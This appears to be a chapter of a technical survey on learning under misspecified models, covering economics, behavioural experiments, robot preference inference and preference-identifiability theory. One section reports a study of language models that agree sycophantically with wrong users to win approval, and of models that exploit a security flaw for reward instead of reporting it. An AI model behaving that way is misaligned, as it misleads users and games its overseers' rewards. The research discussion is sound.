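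When several beliefs fit the data equally well, Berk's theorem does not determine which one a learner will adopt. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that Bayesian updating can still favour some of them. In Jin's example, a worker explains her stalled career by her ability and her circumstances, each measured from 0 to 1. One explanation that fits perfectly is that she has no ability, whatever her circumstances. The other is that she has a certain amount of ability and her circumstances exactly cancel it.

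With n observations, the no-ability explanations that fit almost perfectly form a strip whose width shrinks as 1/√n. The explanations that rely on exact cancellation form a patch that shrinks in both directions, so its area falls as 1/n. The odds in favour of "no ability" therefore grow roughly as √n, and the worker ends up blaming herself.

This result gives a researcher a principled reason to attribute one false belief instead of another. It doesn't help with the seller who is unsure of both numbers, because her equally good beliefs all lie on a line and require the same number of coincidences. The one she adopts depends on her initial beliefs and the prices she happened to try.

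### Whether the agent would notice

The seller who assumes a slope of 1 could discover her mistake by charging 4.33 for a while. She would expect to sell 2.33 units a month but would average 1.33. If monthly sales have a standard deviation of 1, ten months would usually reveal the difference. But she has no reason to run this experiment, because she thinks she already knows the slope. Even if someone ran it for her, Bayesian updating would change only her estimate of the intercept, since she gives every other slope a probability of zero.

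Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, let an agent adopt a new set of models when it observes something impossible under its current ones. In one of their examples, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, people breed cobras to collect it, and the growing number of snakes forces him to rethink. In another, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. It never skips the ritual, so every sunrise is consistent with the belief. The seller at 3.33 is in the tribe's position. Even a bad month would not make her rethink her models, because with bell-curve noise no sales figure is strictly impossible.

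*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) models an agent that worries all its models may be wrong and so chooses more cautiously. The worry fades when a model explains past observations well. It would fade for the seller at 3.33, whose predictions are right on average, but perhaps not for the seller who expects 6.67 sales at a price of 10 and gets 2. Lanzani finds that this changing concern can itself make behaviour cycle.

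### Which false models last

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2026) considers an agent that knows of a rival model and switches to it only if it fits the data sufficiently better. In the seller's case, a rival model with the correct slope predicts the same sales as her own model at a price of 3.33, so it cannot fit the data better while her price stays there.

Ba proves that wrong models can persist in this way against many rivals, including the correct one, even with infinite data. Whether a model persists depends on how accurately it predicts outcomes in equilibrium and how tightly the agent's initial beliefs cluster around that equilibrium. A simple wrong model with firm initial beliefs can be more durable than a complicated correct one, which spreads its probability over many possibilities that turn out to be false. A researcher choosing which misunderstandings to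 include in a model class could reasonably start with simple ones that predict well in the situations the agent encounters most.

False models might also disappear because they cost their owners money. The seller with the wrong slope earns 11% less than she could, so a better-informed owner might eventually replace her. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) shows that competition can instead favour a false model, because a false belief may change how rivals behave.

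Suppose two firms with no costs choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both firms know this, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm thinks that extra output lowers the price only half as much as it really does, and learns the intercept from the prices it sees, it produces 6. The other firm's best response is then to produce 3, and the mistaken firm earns 18. Such firms do better than informed ones while they are rare, but when two of them meet, each earns about 11.5.

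### Evidence from people

Whether people learn like the seller is an empirical question. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested whether feedback corrects the well-known mistake of neglecting base rates. Participants judged the chance that a project was a success. One group knew that 15% of projects were successes and that a test of each project was right 80% of the time. After a positive test the correct answer is 41%, but many people neglect the 15% and give a much higher figure. The mistake persisted through many rounds of feedback. Another group did not know the two percentages and had only the feedback to learn from, yet ended up closer to the right answer. This suggests that a wrong model can stop people from learning what they would otherwise learn from the data.

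Other experiments show that people often count the same evidence twice. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) gave participants reports that partly repeated one another. For example, if one source estimates 60 and another estimates 20, a participant might see the 60 and the average of the two, 40. The best estimate is then 40, but someone who treats the two reports as independent will answer 50. Many participants made this kind of mistake, and drawing their attention to the overlap greatly changed their estimates.

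*Learning to Unlearn* (Fedyaeva, Lukyanov and Tollié, 2025) analyses the same mistake among people who learn by watching each other. Suppose each person has private evidence that is right 60% of the time, and the first two choose the same option. Everyone after them should copy that choice, so later choices add no information, and the chance that the crowd is right stays at 69%. But someone who treats ten identical choices as ten independent pieces of evidence will put it at 98%. In the paper's model, people can pay to learn to read the choices correctly, and under certain conditions this eventually ends any run of wrong ones.

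A field experiment shows that correcting a false belief can change important decisions. Jensen (2010), in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, found that eighth-grade boys in the Dominican Republic greatly underestimated how much secondary school would raise their earnings. Students at randomly chosen schools were told the measured figures, and over the next four years they completed 0.20 to 0.35 more years of school on average than students at the other schools. Everyday experience might not have corrected the boys' belief if they judged by their neighbours, since better-educated adults may live elsewhere, but the experiment doesn't show that the belief arose this way.

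These studies show that people hold false beliefs, that some of these beliefs persist despite feedback, and that information can change them. The studies are weaker evidence for Berk-Nash equilibrium. A direct test would measure a person's false assumption, calculate where their belief should settle, and then let them learn.

### Assistants that learn from approval

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI systems, including to sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree with users who are wrong. In the model, an assistant tries to win the user's approval by either agreeing or giving an honest correction. It assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, honesty does so with probability 1 − θ. It therefore cannot represent a user who usually approves of both.

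Suppose users approve of 80% of honest replies and 60% of sycophantic ones. An assistant that always agrees estimates θ as 0.6, concludes that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. One that is always honest estimates θ as 0.2 and stays honest. Both are Berk-Nash equilibria, although honesty wins more approval. If users instead approve of 40% of honest replies and 20% of sycophantic ones, whichever kind of reply the assistant is giving looks worse than the other, so it switches back and forth. If users approve of honesty more than half the time and of sycophancy less than half the time, only honesty can persist.

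Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A user stated something false, the model chose to agree with or correct the user, and it received a score of 0 or 1. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the prompt contained the last ten choices and scores. The models were reliably honest where the theory predicted it, and switched between the two replies most often when both usually scored 0. When both usually scored 1, some runs ended in honesty and others in sycophancy.

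The pattern fits the theory, but the ten-step memory could also explain it. After ten sycophantic replies in a row, the prompt contains no record of how honest replies score. Suppose a model estimates the two approval rates separately and assumes 50% for any type of reply missing from the prompt. It would also stick with sycophantic replies if they scored above 50%, and abandon them otherwise. This model has too little data about one rate, but it makes no false assumption about how the two rates are related.

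In a second experiment, models chose between reporting a security flaw for a sure 10 points and exploiting it, which gained 100 points if undetected and lost 100 if caught. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. Models with an "overconfident" prompt kept exploiting the flaw even when they were almost always caught, and models with a "pessimistic" prompt almost never exploited it even when there was no risk. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers can make systems safer by restricting the beliefs those systems can form. But the overconfident prompt told the model that the risk was below 10% and that it rarely updated this belief, even after failures. The experiment shows that models follow such instructions, but provides no evidence that they form such rigid beliefs on their own.

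A longer record could distinguish between the two explanations of the sycophancy results. Suppose the prompt lists 90 sycophantic replies, of which 54 won approval, and 10 honest ones, of which 8 won approval. An assistant that makes the false assumption will estimate θ at 0.56 and agree with the user. An assistant that estimates the two approval rates separately will get 60% for sycophantic replies and 80% for honest ones, so it will answer honestly.

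## Inferring what a person wants: a video game and a robot arm

A mistake about someone's beliefs can do more harm when a machine acts on it to help them. Suppose a person wants to turn left but has mixed up two buttons and presses the one for right. The press alone doesn't show which way they want to turn. An assistant that assumes they know the controls will help them turn right, but if it allows for the mix-up, it will help them turn left.

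Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied this problem in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* using Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags with a main engine and two side thrusters. Beginners often crash. Reddy and colleagues assumed that the players chose sensibly for the physics they expected, whereas most earlier methods would have attributed the crashes to random error or a known bias in planning.

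### Inferring the physics a player expects

The method uses the same equations as Rust's model of the bus manager, but the unknowns are the beliefs instead of the rewards. Reddy and colleagues had explained the rules to the players, so they knew what the players were trying to do. They inferred what each player thought the controls would do.

The search adjusts two things together: Q, the value the player places on each action in each state, and T, the physics the player expects. It looks for the Q and T that minimise

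−Σ ln π(action | state) + (ρ/2) × Σ (Q(s, a) − average under T of [R + g × V(next state)])².

The first term is small when the softmax policy π makes the recorded actions probable. The second is small when Q is close to what a player who expected T would calculate for the known reward R. The number ρ sets how strictly Q must match that calculation. Without the second term, Q could fit the actions perfectly but give no information about the physics the player expected.

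Knowing the goal is still not enough if there is only one goal. A player's attempts to reach a single landing site would also fit someone who believes that whatever they press takes the craft straight there. Reddy and colleagues used nine landing sites because a player can't consistently believe that the same press in the same situation leads to nine different places.

They also tried assuming that the player expects only results that some real action could produce, as when someone mixes up buttons. In simulations on a grid of 49 squares, this assumption helped when the simulated person mixed up the buttons in the same way on every square, but its effect varied when the mix-up differed between squares. In another simulation, a person thought the arrow keys set an object's speed, when they actually set its acceleration. The person kept swinging past the target, and the method correctly inferred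 that this person did not believe in inertia.

Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of seven physical parameters, including engine power and the speed of the game, to find which best explained the human players' actions. Game speed affected the fit far more than the other parameters did, so they then varied it alone. The best-fitting speed was slower than the real one and explained the actions better than the real physics did. Forces have less effect at each step of a slower game, which agrees with the researchers' impression that the players underestimated gravity.

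### How much the assistance helped

The assistant uses the inferred physics to work out where the player expects each press to take the craft. It then chooses the action that comes closest to producing that movement in the real game. It doesn't need to know where the player wants to land.

Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without, and varied which came first. With the assistant, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

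| Statement | Average without help | Average with help |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

Reddy and colleagues say this success gives them confidence in the inferred physics, since nobody can observe a player's beliefs directly. But the assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably make the game easier even for someone who understood the physics perfectly. A fairer comparison would include an assistant that slows the craft without modelling the player's beliefs.

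Slow reactions could also explain the slower inferred speed. Players made 18 actions a minute without help and 84 with it. Someone who understands the physics but fires the engine late may look like someone who expects the craft to fall more slowly. A researcher could separate the two explanations by pausing the game and asking the player where the craft will be in two seconds. A false belief about gravity should distort the answer, but slow reactions should not. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

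Once the method has learned someone's false beliefs from tasks with known goals, it can use them to infer an unknown goal. In a grid simulation with mixed-up buttons, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards because it assumed the person knew the controls. Given the learned beliefs, it inferred the rewards accurately. A method that tried to learn the beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage approach. The two-stage approach depends on the person having the same false beliefs in both sets of tasks.

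### A push that the robot's model cannot explain

In the Lunar Lander study, the researchers could state the goal in advance. A household robot often has to infer it, and the robot's designers may have left out something the person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a cup past someone, who pushes the arm away from their body. The robot's model has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people. If the push also happens to lower the arm slightly, the robot will infer that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

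Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the method to people who guide the arm through a whole movement. It assumes that the probability of a path is proportional to

exp(−β × (θ₁ × feature 1 + θ₂ × feature 2 + ...)).

The features might be the cup's total height above the table along the path and how close it comes to a laptop. The weights θ measure how much the person dislikes each one. The rationality coefficient β is the inverse of the temperature, so a lower β means more random movement. Only the product of β and the weights affects the probabilities, so the researchers fix the size of the weights. They could then compare the values of β needed for different weights.

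The calculation for a demonstration has four steps:

1. List the hypotheses. For three features, the researchers used 19 combinations of weights, each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.
2. For each hypothesis, calculate how probable the person's path is compared with 1,500 other possible paths.
3. Update the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule.
4. Check whether the most probable β is low for every combination of weights. If so, the person looks irrational whatever the robot assumes they want, and the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the demonstration.

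In such cases, the robot also automatically learns less. If β is close to 0, the path is about equally probable whatever the weights are, so the demonstration hardly changes the robot's estimate of them.

This calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it. For pushes, Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β separately, from the effort the person wasted. They calculate how the push changed the features in the robot's model and find the gentlest push that would have changed them equally. In its simplest form, the estimate is

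β = k / (2 × (|u|² − |u*|²)),

where u is the real push, u* is the gentlest one and k is the number of directions in which the person can push.

Suppose a person can push the robot sideways or vertically, and the robot's only feature is height. Someone who wants the cup further from their body pushes sideways with a force of 3 and accidentally down with a force of 1. The gentlest push with the same effect on height is straight down with a force of 1. The wasted effort is (3² + 1²) − 1² = 9, so β is about 0.11. Someone who wants the cup lower might push down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 0.3. Their wasted effort is only 0.3² = 0.09, so β is about 11.

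The researchers had earlier asked 12 people to correct particular features, and recorded the values of β when the robot's model included those features and when it did not. The robot uses these records to estimate the probability that its model can explain a new push. If that probability is high, it makes nearly the full change to its weights, and if it is low, almost none.

### The study with the robot arm

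Bobu and colleagues then compared this method with one that learns from every push as if the model could explain it. Another 12 people tried both methods without knowing how either worked. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. The researchers told people the correct movement so that everyone was teaching the same thing.

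When the feature was missing, the new method left the robot's movement significantly closer to the correct one, and its weights fluctuated less. When the feature was present, the researchers found no significant difference between the methods. People also reported less unintended learning with the new method, including less need to undo earlier corrections. But they did not feel significantly more strongly that the robot had understood them or done the task as they wanted. This makes sense, because the method prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing but can't teach it a feature it lacks.

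The result may not carry over fully to other homes and tasks. The researchers calibrated the method with pushes from the same arm, including corrections of the cup's height and angle, the two features in the study. Bobu and colleagues say that poor calibration can seriously harm the method and that they cannot yet automate the calibration.

### Why someone can look irrational

A low β shows that the robot's model predicts a person badly, but not why. Suppose a robot repeatedly sees people choose between two paths, one of which costs 1 unit less according to its model. If someone takes the cheaper path 60% of the time, the estimated β is 0.4. Three very different people could behave this way:

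- One is careless and picks the worse path at random four times in ten.
- One cares about distance from their body, and the cheaper path passes too close to them four times in ten.
- One wrongly thinks the arm will hit a shelf on the left, and the cheaper path is on the left four times in ten.

The robot should average over the careless person's choices, add a new feature for the second person, and perhaps show the third that the arm clears the shelf. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

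With more observations, the robot could tell the three people apart if it also records the circumstances of each choice. The careless person's mistakes follow no pattern. The second person's choices depend on where they are standing, and the third person's choices depend on which side the path is on. Watching the arm pass the shelf safely should change only the third person's behaviour. But a robot that doesn't record where people stand may never find the second person's pattern.

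The opposite mistake is also possible, because a person whose aim is missing from the model can look rational. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping a cup of coffee away from their own bodies, an aim that was not in the model. From one starting position, β was low for every combination of weights, as it should have been. From another, some people's paths also avoided a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect it.

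An aim that the model includes can also produce a low β. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The model's best path went straight down to the table and then along it, so this natural movement looked like a series of mistakes. The robot could identify the aim only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

An aim missing from the model is harder to detect when the model is more flexible, because some combination of features will fit almost any single movement. Bobu and colleagues recommend collecting many varied demonstrations, so that no single wrong explanation fits them all.

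### Misreading actions, information and plans

An observer with a complete list of aims can still misread what the person is doing, for example by being wrong about what counts as an action. If someone stumbles and knocks the robot's arm, the sensors record a push, but the person was not correcting anything. Extracting actions from video requires deciding whether to include reflexes and accidents, but the video doesn't show the mental process that would settle this.

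An observer can also be wrong about what the person knows. Someone who searches three drawers for a key may have forgotten where they put it. An observer who assumes they remember has to explain the search some other way, perhaps by inferring that they like opening drawers.

Long plans are harder still, because the observer may see only part of them. Suppose a musician practises scales for 99 days and gives a concert on the 100th. One model assumes that she enjoys scales and gives them a 99% chance each day, leaving 1% for anything else. Another correctly assumes that she is preparing for the concert but wrongly expects her to break from her plan one day in ten. It therefore gives her real action a 90% chance every day. The log-likelihoods are

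99 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 = −5.6 and 100 × ln 0.9 = −10.5.

The record is about 140 times more probable under the model with the wrong goal. The model with the right goal is slightly wrong about her routine every day, and these small errors together outweigh the other model's large error on the only day that reveals her goal. If the concert were cancelled, the better-fitting model would predict that she keeps practising, and an assistant that relied on it might schedule practice in her free time. An observer could reduce this risk by giving extra weight to occasions when the candidate goals predict different actions.

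In some cases, an observer could predict every choice a person makes and still not know what the person wants. A person may bite their nails at work, on holiday and while watching a film. A reward function that places a high value on nail-biting will predict this well. But many people who bite their nails would rather not, and an assistant meant to help them shouldn't make nail-biting easier.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

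Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. A planner includes all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may prefer tea and choose rationally. They could also prefer coffee and be anti-rational, always picking what they like least. More generally, for any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign. Then

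(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so the pair (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behaviour as (p, R).

Without an assumption about the planner, behaviour does not restrict the reward at all, because for any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward and always behaves that way. An assistant that tries to serve the person also can't rule out a serious failure. Whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the greatest loss that any course of action could cause under any reward function.

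This ambiguity is worse than the one from potential shaping, which data from suitably different environments can often remove. Observing someone in more cafés won't distinguish an anti-rational coffee lover from a rational tea lover, because both will choose tea in every café.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, and anti-rationality sounds needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Their argument that simplicity doesn't help has four steps:

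1. Take any pair that reproduces the behaviour. A short extra instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns it into a program for the behaviour itself. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour.
2. Given a program for the behaviour, another short instruction produces an absurd pair. For example, the person might always take the action with the highest immediate reward, where the reward is 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else.
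3. The absurd pair is therefore only slightly more complex than the behaviour, which places it among the simplest pairs.
4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction. Even if an observer finds the right pair, its opposite is about equally simple.

Two other pairs are also absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and would behave the same way whatever they wanted. In the other, the person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward and gets −1 for whatever they do. The bus example used a similar construction, with the logarithms of the manager's choice probabilities as his rewards.

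These results hold only for programming languages in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest possible program, but they would first need to know the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. The fourth step does not depend on this claim.

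### Replies to the theorem

One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where physicists nevertheless seem to find the right laws by looking for simple ones. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, but an absurd pair would also fit, in which the "law" is that everything happens as it does, whatever the starting conditions. If a short program generates all events from the real laws, a slightly longer one can generate the same events and label them as the law.

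Given this objection, we could look at how the shortest program works, as well as at the pair it produces. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour stores a set of goals and searches for ways to reach them, those goals are good candidates for what the person wants. The absurd pair built from that program would still contain those goals. But the shortest program might instead simulate neurons, with no separate part that represents a reward. An observer would then still need a rule for inferring what the person wants from the program.

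The same difficulty limits evidence from the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and stays in the game against Bob, who is betting confidently. She may want to win money and think, because of her cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, because of his confidence, that he will. These two possible rewards are exact opposites. Seeing that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner would make the first explanation much more likely, but an observer would have to know which part of her brain represents the cards. In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes suggested to Armstrong that even a perfect brain model might not help without a function that gives the associated beliefs, preferences and biases.

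The most practical reply is that modest assumptions may be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and write that their result "is no reason for despair". People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions that don't follow from simplicity alone. For example, an observer might assume that people can usually get what they want in very easy tasks. Under that assumption, someone who can reach either tea or coffee and takes the tea probably wants tea. The assumption rules out general anti-rationality, and the observer can then study the person's mistakes in harder tasks.

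The Lunar Lander study made this kind of assumption by taking it for granted that people who had agreed to play were trying to land between the flags. The crashes alone were also consistent with players who understood the physics and enjoyed crashing. The assumption seems safe, but the theorem shows that the record of play could not have established it. Asking people what they want can help in a similar way, but an observer has to assume that they understand the question and answer honestly.

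### When a small error stays small

Assumptions about people are never exactly right, so it matters how much a slightly wrong one affects the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found a discouraging result for the worst case and a more hopeful one under further assumptions.

In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the observer sees only one choice, 1. In the observer's model, people who pick high numbers have a high reward parameter θ, so the observer infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people with a θ near 0 are unusually drawn to numbers within a billionth of 1. This range is so narrow that the attraction hardly affects their behaviour overall, but it can make a choice of exactly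 1 stronger evidence for a low θ than for a high one.

Hong and colleagues prove that such an example exists for any set of recorded actions, if the actions vary continuously. The error in the reward can exceed half of its possible range when both are measured as squared distances. But they point out that the example needs a bias at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice. The recorded actions are also unrepresentative, because even someone with this bias would rarely choose a number in such a narrow range.

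The hopeful result requires the log-likelihood to curve downwards by at least some amount c as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value. If D is the divergence between the person's real behaviour and what the model predicts for the true reward, then

(error in reward)² ≤ 2D / c.

With unlimited data, no choice of reward can make the model predict better than the real process does, so moving from the true reward to the best-fitting one improves the average log-likelihood by at most D. But if the two rewards are a distance d apart, the curvature makes that improvement at least c × d² / 2. So d can't be large if D is small and c is not.

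Suppose the model says that a person accepts an offer with probability sigmoid(θ), and the true θ is 1. The model predicts 73% acceptance, but the person is slightly cautious and accepts 69% of the time. The observer infers a θ of 0.8, an error of 0.2. Now suppose the true θ is 5. The model predicts 99.3% acceptance, but the person accepts 99.9% of the time. The divergence between the model's predictions and the person's behaviour is about the same in both cases, but the observer now infers a θ of 6.9, an error of 1.9. When someone almost always makes the same choice, the likelihood is nearly flat, so a small error in the model causes a larger error in the inferred θ.

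The curvature also explains why this result is consistent with the worst-case theorems of Skalse and Abate. If the reward can take any form, the likelihood has no curvature in the direction of potential shaping, and the bound gives no guarantee. Hong and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the data identify the reward uniquely.

They also show that a small false belief about how the world works causes a small divergence, but the guarantee is very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their grid simulations, the upper limit on D is 75,000 times the error in the assumed transition probabilities. The actual errors were far smaller. When the simulated person underestimated the chance of slipping into lava or undervalued later rewards, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the divergence.

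Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. The unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. They started with a model that assumed nearly perfect play and gradually mixed in the imitation policy. As the model came to resemble the human policy, the error in the inferred position fell.

This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. There was only one number to infer, and each new model was a step straight towards the right answer. Researchers improving a model of a real person don't know which direction the right answer lies in. Fixing one bias could increase the total error if that bias had been offsetting another.

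### What later work assumes instead

Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Hong and colleagues also report a finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) that an observer who knows the type of irrationality can sometimes infer rewards better from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. For example, a perfectly rational player takes the same route whether the prize at the end is slightly or much better than the alternative. Someone known to give up easily takes it only if the prize is much better, so an observer learns more about the prize's value from their choice.

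Others infer goals and beliefs together, but restrict both to a list of possibilities. *MMToM-QA* (2024) tests AI systems with questions about people searching for objects at home. Each question is about a person's belief given their goal, or their goal given their belief. Suppose someone walks past a cupboard without opening it. They want either a glass or a book, and they may or may not think the glass is in the cupboard. All four combinations are equally likely beforehand. If they would walk past 10% of the time when they want the glass and think it is there, and 90% of the time otherwise, the chance that they want the glass falls from 50% to 36%. If the observer already knows that they want the glass, the chance that they think it is in the cupboard falls from 50% to 10%.

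*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a similar calculation. It lists every combination of goal and starting situation, and multiplies the probability of each by the probability of every action the person takes. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that the person knows the true situation, even though the observer does not. A person with a false belief would be outside this model class, and the observer could mistake their error for evidence of a different goal or situation.

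The two 2026 methods in the section on bus engines also assume a connection between behaviour and reward. One uses a variable planning depth, and the other limits how much reward people lose through their mistakes. That limit rules out the anti-rational coffee lover, as long as anyone who always chose their least favourite drink would lose more reward than it allows.

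## Using flexible predictors to find what a model leaves out

In almost every case so far, researchers had to guess what the model was missing. They could test for beliefs such as linked food boxes or separate routes to the green screen only because they had thought of them. With a large enough record of choices, they can instead train a flexible predictor, such as a neural network, that makes few assumptions about how people choose. If it predicts certain choices much better than the rational agent model does, the rational agent model is probably leaving out something that affects those choices.

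*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) turns this idea into a method and applies it to the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should kill if it could not save everyone. People in more than 200 countries made about forty million decisions. The paper uses the 15.2 million in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Each group could include any of twenty kinds of character, such as girls, doctors, criminals and dogs, and some groups were crossing illegally.

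### Comparing the model with a network

The initial model was a rational agent with softmax choice. It valued saving a group at the sum of the members' utilities, minus one penalty if the car would have to swerve and another if the group was crossing illegally. It had 22 parameters, while the network, which received the same information, had more than 3,000. The network predicted worse than the initial model on small samples, but better once the samples were large enough.

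Listing the dilemmas where the model differs most from the data can miss the model's real mistakes, because chance also produces large differences. Suppose there are 10,000 dilemmas and 100 people answer each. Chance alone moves each percentage by about 5 points, and the largest of the 10,000 chance errors is usually around 20 points, so a real effect of 10 points would be far down the list.

The average squared gap between model and data is the squared gap between model and truth plus the variance of the noise. Comparing the model with the network instead of the data removes the noise but adds the network's errors. This helps once those errors are small enough, which takes a lot of data. Agrawal and colleagues could not measure the errors directly, so they waited until the network predicted better than the choice model.

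The largest gap between the choice model's predictions and the raw data came from a dilemma in which a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the record, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the people. The choice model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of participants made that choice. Chance could hardly produce so large a difference in 649 independent answers, so a fault in the record seems more likely. Either way, changing the model to fit this dilemma would have made it worse.

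The method repeats a short cycle:

1. Fit the choice model and the network to the same decisions.
2. List the dilemmas where their predictions differ most.
3. Look for something these dilemmas have in common, and add it to the choice model.
4. Refit and repeat until the two predict about equally well.

The dilemmas at the top of the first list were ones in which the car could hit a person crossing illegally or swerve into an animal crossing legally. In one, the choice model predicted that 70% of participants would kill the person. The network predicted 27%, and the real figure was 30%. The choice model was wrong because its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that favours people over animals regardless of other circumstances, along with five similar contrasts,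 such as young against old.

| Model | Correct predictions on held-out decisions |
|---|---|
| Initial choice model | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts between groups | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| With pairs of conditions | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three conditions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The total gain is only 1.2 percentage points, partly because the initial model already predicted most dilemmas well. A model that predicted the majority choice in every dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time, but Agrawal and colleagues calculated that figure on the same decisions that determined the majorities, so it overstates the maximum achievable accuracy.

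Searching a large dataset for patterns will always turn some up, so the researchers tested three in new, preregistered experiments. In the first, people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans. The second confirmed most of the predictions about children. Participants largely excused children for crossing illegally unless an adult was with them. In the third, where the crossing had no signal, participants treated men and large people in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally, but were more lenient towards women and athletes.

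Most of the added terms describe what people value rather than what they wrongly believe. The last result could be an exception, since Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants may have persuaded themselves that the man was probably crossing illegally. But participants who cared less about men when the rules were unclear would make the same choices. The researchers could use the network to find where the model failed, but not to tell whether a belief or a preference was responsible.

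### How much of the predictable behaviour a model captures

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a model's completeness as

(loss of a naive rule − loss of the model) / (loss of the naive rule − loss of the best predictor).

Suppose guessing between two options has a loss of 0.69 per choice, the model has a loss of 0.60, and the best possible predictor has a loss of 0.55. The model achieves 0.09 of the possible 0.14 improvement, so it is 64% complete.

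If many people have faced each situation, the best predictor can be a simple table of what they usually did in each one. Using this benchmark, Fudenberg and colleagues found that prospect theory was 95% complete in predicting how much money people think a lottery is worth. In this theory, people misweight probabilities, and the value of money to them need not rise in proportion to the amount. The best model they tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete.

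Completeness depends on which situations the researcher studies and what they record. At the lever, the animal that expected refills pressed 20% of the time soon after emptying the box and 80% of the time later. If early and late decisions are equally common, the best constant agent does no better than guessing and is 0% complete. If 90% of the decisions are early, the best constant agent is 62% complete. If nobody recorded the time since the box was emptied, no predictor could use it, not even a neural network, and the best constant agent would be 100% complete.

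### How much else the model could fit

A model can be nearly complete because it describes people well or because it could fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, distinguish these explanations by fitting the model to randomly generated answers that meet only a few basic conditions, such as valuing better lotteries more highly. For each set of answers, they divide the best-fitting version's error by the naive rule's error. The model's restrictiveness is the average of these ratios, which is 0 if the model can fit every set of answers and 1 if it never does better than the naive rule.

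For prospect theory, the results depend on which parameters are free:

| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the value of money, two for probability weighting | 95% | 0.29 |
| Two for probability weighting | 91% | 0.49 |
| Curvature, one for probability weighting | 84% | 0.43 |
| Curvature only | 18% | 0.81 |

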